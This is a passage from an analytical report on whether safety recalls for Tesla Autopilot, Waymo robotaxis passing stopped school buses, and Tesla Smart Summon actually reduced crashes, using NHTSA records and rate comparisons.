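- In six, the car lost grip, for instance on a wet road.
- In five, the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer while cruise control stayed on.

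The five crashes after accidental switch-offs are the most informative. With the one-pull option on, overriding the steering also turns off cruise control, which should make this type of crash impossible, so the five drivers had probably not turned the option on. Before the recall, 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail happened less than 5 seconds after the driver overrode the steering, which leaves little time to notice an icon on a screen. Making the car slow down is a sensible response, but Tesla left drivers to find the setting in a menu. NHTSA's testers could even change it while driving.

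The testers also covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when cars with and without the update began to warn the driver. Drivers who block the camera, and those in older Teslas without one, may therefore get warnings on the same schedule as before the recall. This result does not show whether the update helps when the camera works.

None of the five changes deals with loss of grip. Tesla released one update to reduce crashes on wet roads and another to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes, but it kept both outside the recall, and NHTSA asked why. These updates also make it harder to compare crashes before and after the recall. If crashes on wet roads became rarer in 2024, the wet-road update would be a more likely reason than the recall's larger on-screen text.

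### Why 20 crashes cannot be compared with 216

NHTSA's records allow a rough count for two periods before the recall and one after it. The table includes only the three types of crash above.

| Period | Crashes | Months | Crashes per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 to August 2022 | 251 | About 56 | 4.5 |
| August 2022 to August 2023 | 216 | About 12.5 | 17 |
| 12 December 2023 to 25 April 2024, cars with the update | 20 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

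After the recall, crashes fell by about three-quarters compared with the year before August 2023, but did not fall compared with the earlier period. The average rose from 4.5 crashes a month in the earlier period to 17 in the later one partly because Tesla sold more cars, and partly because companies did not have to report crashes under the Standing General Order until mid-2021. The increase is therefore not evidence that Autopilot became four times as dangerous.

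The second period is the better baseline, but comparing crash rates still requires knowing how many miles the cars drove on Autopilot. There were 216 crashes before the update and 20 after it, or 9.3% as many. The crash rate was therefore unchanged if updated cars drove 9.3% as many Autopilot miles as the whole fleet had driven in the earlier period. The next table shows other possibilities.

| Autopilot miles after the update, as a share of miles in the earlier period | Change in the crash rate |
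|---|---|
| 5% | 85% higher |
| 9.3% | None |
| 20% | 54% lower |
| 35% | 74% lower |

The last row applies if every car received the update on the first day and drivers used Autopilot as much as before. The true share must have been lower, because the update took time to spread. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 updated cars in Tesla's first report, for the first quarter of 2024, but does not break that number down by month.

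The number of crashes is also uncertain. NHTSA called its count of 20 preliminary, whereas the 216 came from a completed review. If the true mileage share was 30%, an update with no effect would have left about 65 crashes. NHTSA would have counted 20 if it had found just under a third of them by April. That is possible, because Tesla's cars do not report every crash to the company. Tesla receives data mainly when an airbag or similar device deploys, and according to NHTSA, airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

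The 20 crashes prove that the update did not eliminate any of the three types, but they do not show how much it helped, if at all.

### Where the Autopilot query stands

In a May 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the figures that would settle this: weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent, and how many people the company employed to study how drivers use the system.

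Tesla's first answer arrived on 1 July 2024. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), there is no public version because Tesla asked for the entire answer to be kept confidential.

The query appears still open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began, since NHTSA has published no closing document. In September, a Democratic member of Congress urged the agency to act on misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026)). About 99% of the recalled cars had the update by the end of 2025, so no large group without it remains for comparison.

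### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas and Georgia must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm from its side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and past the arm while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had likely occurred.

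Waymo traced the behaviour to a feature meant to help other road users. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how it went wrong:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus.
2. While it waited, the software wrongly predicted that the car was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. A feature that keeps the car from obstructing such vehicles then made it move.
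4. The car passed the bus before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

The feature already existed, but it began to cause this problem only after an August 2025 software release changed how the car predicts what others will do. An improvement to one part of the software had therefore created a hazard in another. A Cruise taxi dragged a woman in San Francisco for a related reason. Its software moved the car out of the way when it should have stayed where it was.

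Waymo changed its driving software to give waiting for the bus priority over getting out of the way. The company installed the change between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. No car had hit anyone. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the violations, since Waymo found a specific cause and the date it started. A later drop in violations is therefore less likely to be just a return to the average than it would be after an unexplained run.

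### Counting the violations

Reports of the violations contain several totals that seem to conflict. They cover different places, dates and definitions.

| Count | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Waymo | Citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 that the company linked to this fault |
| 19 | Austin's school district | Violations that it had documented by 20 November 2025 |
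| 20 | Austin's school district | The same count on 1 December |
| 23 | Austin's school district | The same count in late January 2026 |
| 6 | Atlanta's public schools | Violations in Atlanta |
| Not published | NHTSA | All the incidents in its first investigation, most of them after 17 November 2025 |

Even if all 12 of Waymo's citations came from Austin, that leaves at least seven of the district's 19 violations that Waymo had not linked to the fault. These may have had other causes, in which case fixing the fault would not have prevented them. The November update also included other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, but Waymo's recall report does not describe them.

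The number of violations "after the fix" depends on which date counts as the fix. The district complained of five violations in November, after Waymo had told it about software updates (Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*). Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. A violation on 1 December is better evidence that the problem continued, because every car had the update by then. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reported that it was Austin's 20th.

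Austin's count is useful because cameras on the buses recorded the violations before and after the update, so the company did not control the reporting. The district recorded 19 violations in about the first three months of the school year and four in the next two months, which included the winter holidays. Allowing for the holidays, the rate fell from about six a month to about three. The drop is encouraging, but four violations are too few to rule out chance.

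Austin and Atlanta both asked Waymo not to run its service while children were travelling to and from school (Education Week, 2026). In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it would comply (Topka, 2025). Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). A pause would have been a simple way to restrict the cars to suitable conditions. It would have prevented most encounters with school buses while Waymo checked whether the fixes worked.

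### The remote assistant who answered "No"

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was travelling towards a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped, as it was supposed to after the November update, and was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a question to Waymo's remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes this sequence but does not explain the assistant's mistake.

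Better driving software might have recognised the bus without human help. But the human assistant made the immediate error, and the November update could not have corrected it. The case also counts against the requirement to keep a person able to intervene, at least as Waymo applied it, because the car would presumably have stayed where it was if the assistant had not answered.

A wrong "No" can send a car past a child who is crossing the road, which is far worse than the delay of perhaps a minute caused by a wrong "Yes". An interface could reflect this, for example by requiring a second assistant to agree before the car moves, or by keeping the car stopped while its own software still detects a stop arm. After the Cruise crash, Koopman recommended that a car wait for remote assistance before moving. The events in Austin show that the assistant also needs a clear picture and a question that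 is hard to answer incorrectly.

Human drivers did no better on that street. The other five vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, and four of them passed it before the Waymo did. This comparison is relevant to how dangerous Waymo's cars are, but not to whether the fix worked.

A month earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo how remote assistance staff decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. It also asked how many times each car had encountered one. Encounters are a much better basis for a violation rate than miles, because a car can drive thousands of miles at night or in August without any chance of passing a school bus illegally.

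### What "a majority" means

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025.

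This sounds like proof that the fix failed, but the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the rollout finished. If NHTSA counted incidents up to the day it opened the query, the later period contained about 36 school weeks. With equal numbers of incidents in each period, the weekly rate would have fallen by three-quarters:

(1 ÷ 36) ÷ (1 ÷ 9) = 0.25

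If just over half of the incidents came after the fix, the weekly rate would have fallen by almost 75%, and the rate per mile by even more if Waymo's cars were driving further each week. If 80% came after the fix, the weekly rate would not have changed. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents or the exact share that came after the fix, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

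Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That period includes the summer holiday, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it. If the claim is accurate, a later change may have worked where the November fix did not, or staff may have become better at answering queries from the cars. The evidence so far shows that the first fix was incomplete, but not that it was useless.

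### Smart Summon: six updates and a closed inquiry

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon moves a car slowly through a car park to its owner. It is a Level 2 system, although the owner supervises it from outside the car. They watch the car or the phone app's camera feed, and can stop the car by letting go of a button.

NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.6 million cars in January 2025 because some users had too little time to react before a crash. It closed the case on 3 April 2026, after Tesla had released six software updates:

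| Date | Updates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | 2 | Detect blocked cameras |
| 20 and 30 January 2025 | 2 | Miss fewer cameras blocked by snow or condensation |
| 6 February 2025 | 1 | Respond better to moving gates |
| 20 November 2025 | 1 | Detect more objects, using a second neural network |

The published totals differ here too. NHTSA's *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025) listed 16 incidents when the investigation began, 12 of them from an older version of the feature. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), which closed the investigation, lists 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes. Reuters rounded the 97 to "about 100 crashes" in Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Tesla supplied 142 of the 159 incidents after NHTSA asked for its records,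 so the rise from 16 does not mean that the feature became more dangerous during the investigation. The company had reported none under the Standing General Order, which covers only roads open to the public.

Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* states that NHTSA found the updates had adequately addressed the issues. The closing document is more cautious. It says NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, with no injuries, and that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed. NHTSA published no before-and-after crash counts for any of the updates. Five of the six updates came out within about a month of the investigation's start, so their effects would be difficult to separate even with all the dates.

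The agency sensibly compared incidents with the number of times people used Smart Summon. If the "millions" of sessions means at least two million, no more than about one session in 20,000 led to a known crash. The true rate is probably higher, since owners may not report minor scrapes. But even several times as many scrapes would not make Smart Summon comparable with a system that hits stopped vehicles at 70 mph.

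The supervisors in these cases made mistakes much like those of drivers on the road. In two crashes in snowy car parks, the app showed that snow was blocking a camera, but neither user stopped the car. Other users could not see all round the car when it began to reverse. Tesla's six updates, as the closing document describes them, improved what the car could detect but did not give the user a full view. That may be the right choice for a slow car that can stop almost immediately, because the user does not need to notice a bollard that the software detects.

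### Changing the warnings or changing the driving

The Autopilot recall changed what drivers saw and had to do. Waymo's update and the six Smart Summon updates mainly changed how the car detected things or decided when to move, which a company can test much more directly. Before releasing an update, it can replay the recording of a school bus in Atlanta through the new software and check whether the car stays still, and it can do the same for every other violation it knows about.

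Replaying a crash cannot show whether a driver would have looked up if the warning had been larger, because the recording contains only that driver's response to the old warning. Drivers in the study by Mueller and colleagues also learned within weeks how to quieten the warnings, so a new interface may become less effective over several months. A test of a new interface therefore has to follow real people for months.

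Changes to driving software carry a different risk because a later release can break something that worked before, as Waymo's did in August 2025. A test on old recordings shows only that the current version handles those events. A company therefore has to repeat the school-bus test on every later version, and it needs a way to notice failures that nobody has recorded yet. Waymo found the first violation through its own monitoring and finished rolling out the updated software about eight weeks later.

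The two kinds of fix also differ in who has to act. Waymo owns its cars, so it updated all of them within 12 days, whereas the most useful part of Tesla's remedy for accidental switch-offs depended on two million owners turning on a setting.

### The study that nobody has published

No published study has measured a change in crashes after a manufacturer changed its driver monitoring, its warnings or the roads on which partial automation works. Some research comes close. Reagan and colleagues filmed Volvo drivers before and after the company made its warnings more insistent, but they measured attention rather than crashes, and they filmed different drivers in each period. Tesla estimated that its update for poor visibility might have made a difference in three of nine past crashes, but that estimate does not cover crashes after the update.

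A manufacturer could run such a study during an ordinary software release by randomly choosing which cars get the update first. The two groups would have similar drivers, roads and weather, and the same reporting rules would apply to both. Some cars already update later than others without random selection. About 209,000 Teslas did not yet have the Autopilot remedy when the company filed its first quarterly report. Comparing such cars with those updated earlier is less reliable, because cars that go months without an update may spend much of that time parked.

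The Autopilot figures indicate how large such a comparison would need to be. At 17 crashes a month across the fleet, half the cars would have about 26 crashes in three months. If the update halved the rate, the updated half would have about 13, a difference that chance could still just about explain. After six months, the expected numbers would be 52 and 26, a much more convincing difference.

One objection is that a company should not withhold a safety update from a million drivers for half a year. A shorter, randomised rollout would avoid most of that delay, since updates already reach cars at different times. It would produce too few serious crashes for a clear result, but manufacturers could also count more frequent events, such as emergency braking or last-second responses to hazards by drivers. These are surrogate measures, and a company would still have to combine crash data from several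 releases to find out whether they predict crashes.
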